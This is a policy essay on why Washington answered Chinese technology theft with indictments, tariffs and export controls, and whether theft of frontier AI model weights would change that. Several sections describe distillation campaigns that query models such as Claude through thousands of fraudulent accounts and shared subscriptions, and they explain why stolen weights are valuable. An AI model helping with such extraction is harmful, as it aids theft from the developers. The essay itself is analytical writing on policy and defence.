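# Why the United States Answered Chinese Technology Theft Only with Legal and Economic Tools, and Whether Stolen AI Weights Would Change That

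## What counts as technology theft, and how can a government answer it?

Technology theft means taking another country's technical secrets without permission, through hacking, insiders or deception. The United States has accused China of it for more than a decade, over technologies as different as jet-engine parts, memory chips and artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese officials deny the charge. Washington has responded mainly with legal and economic tools: indictments and prosecutions, sanctions, tariffs, export controls, and restrictions on investment and visas. It has mostly avoided stronger responses, which here means covert sabotage, destructive cyberattack, and the threat or use of military force.

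A handful of American companies now build frontier AI models, meaning models about as capable as any that exist, and a thief who copied the right files could run one without having built it. By early December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed a Chinese theft of that kind. Whether Washington would respond to one as it did to the theft of engine designs depends on why it used only legal and economic tools then.

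### How technology leaves a company

Hackers can steal secrets from abroad. In 2009 intruders working from China broke into Google and more than thirty other companies, including Adobe, Northrop Grumman and Dow Chemical, in a campaign investigators named Operation Aurora. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) counts it among the early large thefts of intellectual property from American technology firms. The intruders also targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human-rights activists. The operation therefore combined commercial espionage, in which a state spies to give its country's companies a competitive advantage, with national-security espionage, which serves military, diplomatic or intelligence purposes and which most states practise.

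Employees can steal technology without hacking, by using the access their jobs give them. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account. During that time Ding was also discussing a chief technology officer's post at one Chinese company and setting up another. The files described the chips, network cards and software that Google combines into supercomputers for training AI models, but did not include the trained models themselves. A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A judge later dismissed the economic espionage counts and sentenced Ding to 12 months, and the government is appealing the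 dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Economic espionage, unlike ordinary trade-secret theft, requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, so for now the case has established theft but no link to Beijing.

Sometimes a company hands over its know-how itself because a government has made that a condition of doing business. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found in March 2018 that China used joint-venture requirements, caps on foreign ownership, and licensing reviews to require or pressure American firms to transfer technology. China required the Spanish wind-turbine maker Gamesa, for example, to use parts from local manufacturers. Within a few years those manufacturers were also supplying Chinese turbine makers, which overtook Gamesa with the help of favourable loans.

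Chinese officials answer that Western firms share technology willingly in exchange for access to the market, and a 2019 Chinese law bans forced transfer. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy institute in Washington, told the US government that the practice continues. Whether it is theft is debatable, since the firm signs the contract and could in principle stay out of China. USTR called the practice "unreasonable or discriminatory", which is the language of a trade dispute. Of all the channels, forced transfer is the one that a tariff suits best and sabotage suits least.

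China also acquires a good deal of technology outside these channels, either lawfully or by breaking laws other than those against theft. Lohn notes that China buys data from commercial vendors and recruits scientists through state talent programmes, and that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips. Hiring a scientist is not theft, and smuggling a chip breaks export rules without revealing a secret. But these categories overlap in practice. Ding applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai while still holding Google's files.

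### Copying a model and imitating one

An AI language model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. Developers first choose the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. They then train the model on huge quantities of text and other data, gradually adjusting the weights until it gives useful answers, so the weights end up containing nearly everything the developer paid for.

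RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained why model weights are worth stealing. To reproduce a frontier model's weights from scratch, a rival needs the data, algorithms and computing power that went into the original. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both small models by 2026 standards. A thief who already has the weights needs only the architecture and enough chips to run the model. More employees know the architecture, an engineer can memorise it, and the thief might work it out from the weights anyway. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The thief can also run the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

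Model weights are closer to a finished machine than to a blueprint, unlike most of what China has been accused of taking. Lohn's example of the older problem is the machine that prints the most advanced chips. It is very hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping it running depends on engineers' decades of experience. But a set of weights covers only one model, and a thief who wants to build the next one still needs the training methods, which Lohn lists as a separate target for theft.

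Frontier weights fill terabytes of storage, which offers some protection because an unusual transfer of that size is easier to notice than the theft of a few documents. But once a copy leaks, nobody can recover it. By 2024, RAND researchers had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its day had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

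Distillation can capture some of a model's value without the weights ever leaving the owner's servers. A developer sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. In a November 2024 paper, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this case and reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper system but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

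AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over how much distillation is done and how the distiller gets access to the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which generated more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has a commercial interest and has long campaigned for chip export controls, but the US government has since made similar accusations against six companies in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three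 agencies, which are responsible for electronic intelligence, civilian cyber defence and federal policing, called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

Stealing a model's weights is clearly theft, but it is less clear whether distillation is. Reuters says outright that distillation is not illegal. Lohn is more careful, and finds it uncertain whether hostile distillation breaks American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. Distillation through fake accounts does plainly violate the companies' terms of use. It is probably fairest to say that the customer gets access by deception, but the answers are something the company was selling.

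Distillation also differs from stealing weights in that it works only on a model the distiller can query. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general use, and Lohn told the commission that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Companies are likely to withhold the models that a government would least like to lose, and a rival cannot distill a model that is withheld.

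### What a government can do about it

A government that discovers a theft may want to punish the thief, deter further attempts, keep the thief from benefiting, or satisfy a public that expects a reaction. Few responses do all four. The table lists responses from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What the government does | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Private protest | Raises the matter behind closed doors | Warns the other side and lets it back down without losing face; the public never hears of it |
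| Public accusation | Names those responsible and publishes evidence | Embarrasses them, alerts other victims, shows voters that someone has noticed |
| Indictment | Charges people or companies with crimes | Punishes those whom a court can reach; makes travel risky for the rest |
| Sanctions and export controls | Cuts firms off from money, goods or technology | Punishes, and denies some of the benefit if the thief still needs foreign supplies |
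| Diplomatic expulsion | Sends officials home or closes a consulate | Disrupts spying that embassies run; does little about hackers who work from their own country |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly corrupts the stolen material or the machines that use it | Delays or denies the benefit; deters only if the thief guesses who did it |
| Destructive cyberattack | Wipes data or breaks equipment on a scale the target cannot miss | Punishes, delays, and shows the thief that its own systems are exposed |
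| Military force | Threatens or carries out strikes | Punishes most heavily and can destroy data centres, though not a copy stored somewhere unknown |

The table orders the responses roughly, and mainly by how far each departs from the ordinary dealings of two countries at peace. A later response isn't always more damaging. Sanctions on a large company can do more damage than the expulsion of a few diplomats, and a small act of sabotage might do less than either. The sharpest break comes after expulsion. Governments use the responses up to and including expulsion openly and fairly often, while the three after it damage property or kill people and invite retaliation in kind.

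In 2026 alone, Washington used several of the milder responses over AI. Commerce Department officials complained privately about distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that their Chinese counterparts defended the technique and made no concrete commitments. The three agencies made their public accusation in September. In October Washington sanctioned five Chinese companies with ties to Ding, and in November it promised tighter chip controls.

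Most punishments leave the thief with the stolen secret. The October sanctions, for example, came more than three years after Ding uploaded the last of the files, and they recovered nothing. Export controls can reduce the secret's value. The best-known instrument is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive American goods or technology without a licence. Limits on chips can make a stolen model less valuable because it is of little use to someone who cannot run it at scale. They reduce its value only in part, and only while the thief depends on American suppliers.

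Deterrence is difficult because the thief has to expect punishment and know what it is for. A private protest makes the reason clear but does almost no harm. Covert sabotage can do great harm, but a laboratory whose training runs keep failing may assume its own engineers made mistakes.

### Five explanations for restraint

Five reasons could account for Washington's preference for the upper part of the table:

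- The harm was diffuse, in that the thefts fell on many firms over many years and no single loss seemed worth a crisis.
- The two economies depend on each other, so China can hit back at American firms, as it did in June 2026 when it barred exports of goods with military uses to ten US defence companies, a step that Associated Press' *China hits back at US sanctions on tech giants* (2026) describes as a reply to American restrictions on Chinese technology firms.
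- Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and which government stands behind it, was uncertain; even in their September advisory NSA, CISA and FBI wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation.
- The United States spies too, and a harsh reply to Chinese espionage would have given others a precedent to use against its own.
- Officials feared escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict as each side answers the other, between two countries with nuclear weapons.

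Several of these explanations may be true at once, but to be convincing, each has to pass two tests. First, it has to fit the historical record. If uncertain attribution held Washington back, for instance, Washington should have responded more forcefully when it was sure who was responsible. Second, it has to hold in a hypothetical case where China copies the weights of a frontier AI model and the US government judges the result a decisive strategic loss, one that could shift the balance of power against the United States as well as cost it money. That judgement might be mistaken, but it would still drive the decision, because a president choosing between another round of sanctions and an act of sabotage would have to act on what the government believed at the time.

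## What did the United States do, and did it ever go further?

American officials complained to Beijing about hacking for years before they charged anyone. Public retaliation began in May 2014, when the Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's military. Over the next twelve years, Washington imposed tariffs on most Chinese imports and restricted exports of a class of computer chips.

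### Charges, a threat and a promise

A grand jury in Pittsburgh charged the five officers with hacking Westinghouse, US Steel, Alcoa, Allegheny Technologies, the American arm of the solar-panel maker SolarWorld, and a steelworkers' union. According to the indictment, the hackers took designs for nuclear-plant piping from Westinghouse while it was building reactors with a Chinese state company, and pricing and cash-flow data from SolarWorld while it was fighting Chinese competitors in a trade case. Prosecutors chose clear cases of commercial espionage so that the United States could condemn spying for companies without condemning spying in general.

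Beijing called the charges fabricated and pulled out of a joint working group on cyber issues. None of the five officers has stood trial. In practice, the indictment made their names and faces public and made it risky for them to travel.

In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order that could do more damage than indictments. It let the Treasury freeze the American assets of foreigners responsible for serious hacking and bar Americans from dealing with them. It also covered companies that knowingly used trade secrets others had stolen by hacking. A Chinese manufacturer could now lose access to the American financial system for profiting from an army unit's work, though an indictment of the hackers would not have affected it.

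The order soon served as a threat. In late August 2015, American newspapers reported that the White House was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington a few weeks later, and the theft of millions of federal personnel records had angered Congress that summer. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge was not legally binding, and it left both countries free to spy on each other for military and diplomatic purposes.

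Washington then held the sanctions back. Goldsmith and Williams (2018) pointed out in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* that, more than three years later, the Treasury had punished Iranians, North Koreans and Russians over cyber activity but had still not sanctioned China for commercial hacking. The Treasury did eventually use the order against Chinese firms. In January 2025, for instance, it sanctioned a Sichuan company over break-ins at American telephone networks. But those break-ins were national-security espionage, which the 2015 pledge had never covered.

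### Did the hacking stop?

Detected Chinese hacking declined for a while. The American security firm FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and in June 2016 it published a monthly count of the networks they had broken into. The count fell from about sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Most of the victims were American.

The timing gives some support to the case for the indictments. FireEye dated the steady decline from about the middle of 2014, soon after the charges and more than a year before the pledge. But besides the charges, FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the military and the publicity that Chinese hackers had been getting since 2013. And a security firm can count only the intrusions it detects, so the graph would have looked much the same if the hackers had simply become harder to spot.

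Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department lawyer, and Williams, a China specialist at Yale, thought that was a large part of what had happened. They believed the hackers had become better at hiding their tracks and their links to the state, and that Xi's anti-corruption campaign had stopped officers from hacking on the side for private clients. Neither change required Beijing to give up commercial espionage. By late 2018 American officials reported that the espionage was back at full strength, though Goldsmith and Williams acknowledged that better detection might explain some of the increase.

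The Justice Department's cases showed that the theft had continued, since several of the intrusions they covered took place after Xi made the pledge. In November 2017 the department unsealed charges against three employees of a Chinese security company, after asking Beijing for help and getting no meaningful answer. In October 2018 it charged two Chinese intelligence officers over thefts from thirteen American firms. That December it charged two alleged members of APT10, a group whose campaign prosecutors said had lasted twelve years.

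Goldsmith and Williams concluded that, judged by its stated aims, the strategy was "a magnificent failure". Their main argument was that China gains technology worth billions of dollars, and its government is unlikely to give that up because an indicted officer may be embarrassed and can't safely holiday abroad. They also argued that indictments can make matters worse. When a government announces a huge theft and then does little about it, it shows other potential thieves that its networks are weak and that it won't retaliate. The indictment also reveals something about how the government watches foreign hackers.

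Defenders of the strategy point first to its effect in 2015. That November, James Lewis, a cyber-policy expert in Washington, said the indictments had had "an amazing effect in China, more than we could have hoped for". John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division when it charged the five officers, has made a more modest argument by analogy with property law. An owner who lets people walk across the lawn for long enough may lose the right to stop them, and a government that never objects to commercial hacking may find that other states treat it as normal. On this view an indictment is useful even if the hacking continues, because it puts an objection on record, with evidence. Allies can then add their own objections, as Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and others did on the day of the APT10 charges.

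The United States was able to reach some of the defendants. In 2018 Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation, and extradited him to Ohio. An American court sentenced him to twenty years in prison, but the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

Goldsmith and Williams seem to be right that the indictments did not deter China, which went on stealing. The defenders' better arguments are mostly about other benefits. Goldsmith and Williams have weaker evidence against the claim that the charges helped to produce the 2015 pledge. Beijing negotiated only when sanctions also looked likely, so no one can say what the indictment would have achieved alone. Goldsmith and Williams also limited their verdict to the public record and accepted that indictments might work differently alongside trade measures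 and secret operations.

### Tariffs, prosecutions and blacklists

President Donald Trump's first administration relied more on trade measures. In March 2018, the USTR investigation that documented forced technology transfer also found that China was still breaking into American companies' networks in line with its industrial plans. Trump used the findings to impose a 25 per cent tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods that July. China retaliated with its own tariffs, and by autumn 2019 American tariffs covered about two-thirds of imports from China.

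These tariffs hurt China far more than any indictment had. Goldsmith and Williams accepted that the trade war was in part a robust penalty for theft, but they objected that Beijing could not tell which part of it was punishment for theft. Trump talked constantly about the trade deficit, and American negotiators also complained about subsidies and market access. A penalty deters a particular act only if the offender can escape it by stopping. A Chinese official in 2018 had little reason to believe that less hacking would mean lower tariffs.

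In the deal that paused the trade war in January 2020, China promised to protect trade secrets and to stop pressing foreign firms to hand over their technology. It also promised to buy much more from the United States, but bought far less than it had promised. Most of the tariffs stayed in place under President Joe Biden. The two governments disagree about whether China kept its promise on technology, and ITIF was still reporting forced technology transfer in 2025.

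Prosecutors meanwhile went after thieves inside the United States. In November 2018 the Justice Department set up the China Initiative and told federal prosecutors to look for economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The initiative produced some solid cases, including Xu's. But many others concerned scientists accused of hiding Chinese grants or appointments, which is a disclosure offence rather than theft. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases by December 2021 and found that only about a quarter included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. A judge acquitted one professor, Anming Hu, and prosecutors dropped their case against another, Gang Chen of MIT. The department closed the initiative in February 2022, saying that it had created a harmful impression of bias.

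The Entity List did damage faster. Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was building a factory to make memory chips with technology allegedly stolen from the American manufacturer Micron. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the list, and the Justice Department charged it a few days later. Suppliers of American chipmaking machines withdrew their engineers, and within months the factory's production plans had stalled. The criminal case took more than five years and ended in February 2024, when a judge acquitted Jinhua for lack of proof.

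The case shows why officials came to prefer export controls. The Commerce Department didn't have to prove theft, and its controls disrupted production of the chips that the stolen designs were for. This worked only because Jinhua couldn't make chips without American machines.

The Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to the Entity List in May 2019. American prosecutors had accused Huawei of stealing trade secrets, including the design of a phone-testing robot, but the department mainly cited alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. Huawei lost access to American software and then to the most advanced chip factories, and its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. By 2023 it was again selling phones with an advanced processor, this time made in China.

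On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration moved from listing individual companies to restricting a technology, requiring licences for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines and expertise for making advanced chips. The rules applied whether or not the buyer had stolen anything. The Commerce Department justified the rules by citing China's use of computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as it could.

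Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by making slightly weaker chips for China that fell just within the limits, and Washington restricted those a year later. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used such chips to train the model that startled American investors in January 2025. So the controls did not stop Chinese companies from building strong models, but they made computing power scarce and expensive, which gave those companies a reason to smuggle chips, rent them abroad, and copy what American models could already do.

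### The response to distillation

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in early 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The White House did not make policy on distillation until more than a year later. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser, signed a memorandum, NSTM-4, that accused foreign entities, based mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

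According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memorandum committed the government to telling American AI companies who was targeting them and how, helping those companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable. Only the last commitment concerned punishment, and it did not bind the government to any particular action.

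Even helping the companies coordinate was difficult. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competitors, and their lawyers worry that sharing information might break antitrust law, so a company that spots a network of fake accounts may hesitate to warn the next target. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recommended that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission settle the antitrust question with a joint statement, as they had done for cybersecurity information in 2014.

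China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and its embassy objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

Congress had started on penalties of its own. On 15 April two members introduced a bill against the extraction of "key technical features" from closed American models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A week later the Foreign Affairs Committee backed it unanimously. As Just Security describes the bill, it would work in stages:

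- The executive branch would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks, who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts, and whether a government had helped.
- A public list would name the attackers, and Congress would get a report and then annual updates for three years.
- A committee of government departments would vote on adding those attackers, and certain companies they own, to the Entity List.
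- The president could freeze their assets and block their transactions, but would not have to.

Just Security defends the discretion in the last step because a president who must impose sanctions loses the leverage that comes from offering to withhold them in return for better behaviour. The 2015 pledge supports that argument, since Xi made it to head off sanctions that Obama was free not to impose. But after Washington had left the threat unused for a few years, the theft was back and the threat had lost much of its force, which supports the opposite argument. Just Security itself calls the disappointing record of American responses to Chinese theft "a fair warning".

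The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost about $35 million over five years, which suggests that much of it is investigation and paperwork. Just Security thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it and the government to put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, so neither seems to have happened by then. A later House proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is gentler. Johnson (2026) reported in October, in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that it would have a federal standards agency define a distillation attack and then write voluntary guidance for companies.

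A more specific accusation followed against the Chinese company Moonshot, which in July had released Kimi K3, a cheap and capable model that American businesses began to adopt. Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build the model, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026). He added that ordinary distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* concluded that the administration accepts small-scale or authorised distillation but considers large covert campaigns through fraudulent accounts to be theft.

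Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that for the second kind "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) had reported in June that a panel of officials had already approved listing those firms, but the government had held back. Also that July, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the leading models. If that result is typical, distillation had not yet given China the abilities that worried Washington most.

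On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory giving the fullest account so far of the distillation. They said it went back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese companies had targeted Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. One of the cheaper methods they described was to buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The advisory imposed no penalty, and its practical use was to help American companies recognise distillation traffic.

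In October the Treasury sanctioned Chinese AI companies over the files that Ding took from Google. By late November, the United States appears not to have followed the advisory with any sanctions or Entity List additions specifically for distillation.

The strongest measure concerned chips. American law stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips, but for years they had rented the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and used them over the internet. On 15 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to close this gap. Overseas data centres that serve customers from China and several other countries must now identify the end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion, need additional licences, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China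 from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

The rule's official purpose was to stop companies from getting around existing export controls. The announcement from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention distillation. But the rule and distillation are connected in practice, because a developer who has collected millions of answers from Claude still needs many chips to train a model on them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, had criticized NSTM-4 for leaving out this link and recommended a policy that addressed it.

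There are early signs of an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.AI, one of the companies in the September advisory, had missed the planned release of its next flagship model. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The sources were unnamed people familiar with the companies, and most of this is forecast because the rule was only days old. One source blamed Z.AI's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which the American laboratories had built themselves. Z.AI also released a smaller model that week and said it performed as well as models about three times its size. If so, the company is already finding ways to manage with less computing power.

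### Where the record goes beyond law and economics

The United States mostly used legal and economic tools, but in July 2020 it also gave China 72 hours to close its consulate in Houston, which Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called a hub of spying and intellectual-property theft. This was an unusually severe diplomatic step. China responded within days by closing the American consulate in Chengdu, and neither country took the exchange further.

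The FBI has also deleted Chinese malware from computers whose owners did not know it was there. In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state exploited flaws in its email software and installed hidden access tools on thousands of servers. Many owners failed to remove the tools. With a court's permission, the FBI connected to hundreds of those servers in the United States and sent a command that made the tools erase themselves. In operations that ended in January 2025, it used a similar method to remove a Chinese spying program from about 4,200 American computers. The French police helped, as did Sekoia, a French security company that had worked out how to trigger the program's own delete function.

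These operations were technical and fairly aggressive, since government agents altered private computers without asking the owners first. But they were still defensive, because the FBI only cleaned up hacked machines in the United States, with a judge's advance approval, and did not touch the hackers' own equipment or anything already stolen.

It is much harder to judge what the United States may have done in secret. In 2018 the Pentagon announced that it would "defend forward", which meant disrupting hostile hackers at the source, and the Trump administration loosened the rules on military cyber operations. Goldsmith and Williams thought operations against Chinese thieves might already be under way, but found no public evidence of them. Reuters revealed in March 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run a covert campaign against China's leaders on Chinese social media. That campaign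 had nothing to do with stolen technology, but it shows that the United States was willing to act covertly against China at the time and could keep such action out of the news for about five years.

A large destructive attack would have been harder to hide than a small one. Chinese agencies have publicly accused the United States of hacking a university and other institutions, and they would have an obvious reason to publicise the destruction of a laboratory or chip factory. A small operation, such as wiping one hacking group's servers or corrupting a few stolen files, could easily have escaped notice, or Beijing might have kept quiet about it. The public record is therefore good evidence that the United States did not use military force or cause large-scale destruction, but only weak evidence that it avoided minor sabotage.

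The 2014 indictment and the listing of Jinhua were plainly responses to theft, but it is less clear whether the other measures were. The tariffs had several motives, the Commerce Department listed Huawei mainly over Iran, and the chip controls were meant to slow China's military and would have made sense even if China had never stolen anything. These broader measures did far more economic damage than the narrow ones, so "restraint" is a slightly misleading word. Washington was willing to hurt Chinese companies badly and even to risk a trade war, but as far as anyone outside government can tell, it avoided sabotage.

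Since 2014 the United States has answered Chinese technology theft with legal, economic and diplomatic measures, and with court-approved technical clean-ups at home. There is no public evidence that it ever responded with sabotage, destructive cyberattacks or military force.

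## Was the harm too spread out to justify more, and would stolen weights be different?

A government will risk more over one large, visible loss than over thousands of small ones, and Chinese technology theft mostly caused small ones. Hackers or an employee took a design from one company, which usually stayed in business. The damage, if there was any, came years later, when a Chinese competitor sold a similar product for less. By then the company also faced Chinese subsidies and lower wages, and it had made mistakes, so nobody could say how many of its lost sales were due to the theft.

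Even a theft that nearly destroyed an American company did too little damage to be noticeable in an economy of some $15 trillion. In 2011 Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, stole control software from American Superconductor, a supplier in Massachusetts, by recruiting one of the supplier's engineers in Austria. Sinovel was also the supplier's biggest customer, and it stopped buying. The Justice Department later said American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in share value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. A jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and the judge fined it $1.5 million on top of a settlement worth $57.5 million.

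### Adding up the losses

Officials and campaigners tried to add the many small losses into one large figure. In 2010 Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency, valued American intellectual property at $5 trillion and said that thieves took about $300 billion of it over computer networks each year, according to Conversable Economist's *U.S. Intellectual Property and China* (2013). The IP Commission (2013), a private group led by former director of national intelligence Dennis Blair and former ambassador to Beijing Jon Huntsman, reached a similar total of hundreds of billions of dollars a year and traced between 50 and 80 per cent of the problem to China. News reports, such as one in Carrier Management (2013), gave the figures as $300 billion and 2.1 million jobs. The $300 billion roughly equalled American exports to Asia, a comparison that seems to have been more a guide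 to scale than a calculation.

Four years later the IP Commission (2017) gave a range of $225 billion to $600 billion a year and explained how it had got there. It added up three kinds of loss:

| Kind of loss | Low estimate | High estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | Took the estimated value of fakes ($143–203 billion) and assumed that a fifth of it displaced genuine sales |
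| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | Assumed 0.1 per cent of American GDP |
| Stolen trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion | Assumed 1 to 3 per cent of American GDP |

Trade secrets are the part closest to technology theft, and they make up about four-fifths of the low total and nine-tenths of the high one. Nobody had counted these losses, and the 1 to 3 per cent estimate came from a 2014 study by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and a business group, which inferred the scale of the theft from other activities. The economist Stephen Roach called the evidence flimsy, objecting that these activities included drug trafficking, corruption and illicit financial flows. The range covers theft by anyone, although people in Washington often quote it as the cost of Chinese theft alone.

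Roach's objection appears in China IPR's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019), where Mark Cohen, a former intellectual-property attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, traced how such numbers spread. An earlier set of popular figures, $250 billion and 750,000 jobs, may come from a 1993 magazine article. Cohen had used the $250 billion figure himself when arguing for a higher diplomatic rank. He also disliked the use of customs records to estimate China's share. In 2015, 87 per cent of the counterfeit goods that American customs officers seized came from mainland China or Hong Kong, but those seizures don't measure trade-secret theft. Cohen pointed out that if Washington based its priorities on customs seizures, it would worry most about clothes, watches and shoes.

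More cautious agencies produced smaller estimates or none. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 2010 that it could not estimate the economic effect of counterfeiting and piracy. The US International Trade Commission estimated that Chinese infringement cost American firms $48.2 billion in 2009, with a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion because many firms could not work out what they had lost. Applying the IP Commission's 50 to 80 per cent to a total of $300 billion puts China's share at $150 billion to $240 billion, three to five times the Trade Commission's $48.2 billion.

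The trade commission's figure looks more trustworthy because it at least started from what firms reported, but it could easily be too low. Although Cohen doubted the big numbers, he thought Chinese manufacturers owed American firms a great deal in unpaid royalties. China's share of world information technology exports rose from 2 per cent in 1996 to 33 per cent in 2015, while China bought very little technology directly from the United States.

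An uncertain total like this can support a tariff, which also falls on a whole economy. Cohen noted, though, that the 2018 tariffs did not closely match any estimate of loss and were unlikely to compensate any individual victim. The total is much harder to use as grounds for sabotage, because a president who ordered an attack on a Chinese laboratory would have to explain what that laboratory had done, and an estimate based on a percentage of GDP would not show that.

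### Why victims kept quiet

Companies often hid the harm. Admitting the loss of valuable secrets can lower a firm's share price and weaken investors' confidence in its managers. The firm will probably also have to say where the thief came from. The IP Commission found that if the thief's country was an important market, a firm might write the theft off as a "cost of doing business". Some firms did not report a theft because they did not know about it, since copying a file leaves the original in place. The value of a stolen secret might become known only at a suspect's trial, or when the victim went out of business.

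In January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its network during Operation Aurora. Few of the thirty or so other victims did the same. Their silence made it harder to argue for a stronger response, because officials needed victims who would say publicly what they had lost.

An AI company whose model weights had gone to China would have some of the same reasons to keep quiet. Investors would ask why it had failed to protect its most valuable asset. But it would have less to fear from Beijing. Lohn told the congressional commission that the big American AI companies block access to their services from China, and China blocks them too, so they have few Chinese sales to protect. California and New York have laws requiring AI developers to report incidents, though only in general terms. Lohn suggested that the federal cyber-defence agency might be able to order AI developers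 to report breaches. The companies seem willing to involve the government when the stakes are high enough, as they did over cryptography in 2026.

If Washington held back because the harm was scattered, it should have reacted more strongly when a theft was concentrated and plainly serious. Sometimes it did. The memory-chip designs allegedly taken from Micron threatened one strategic industry, and the Commerce Department halted the Chinese factory within months. But over several years up to 2014, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, helped two hackers in China take data on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters, which are among the most important aircraft in the American air force. The United States prosecuted Su, and in 2016 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

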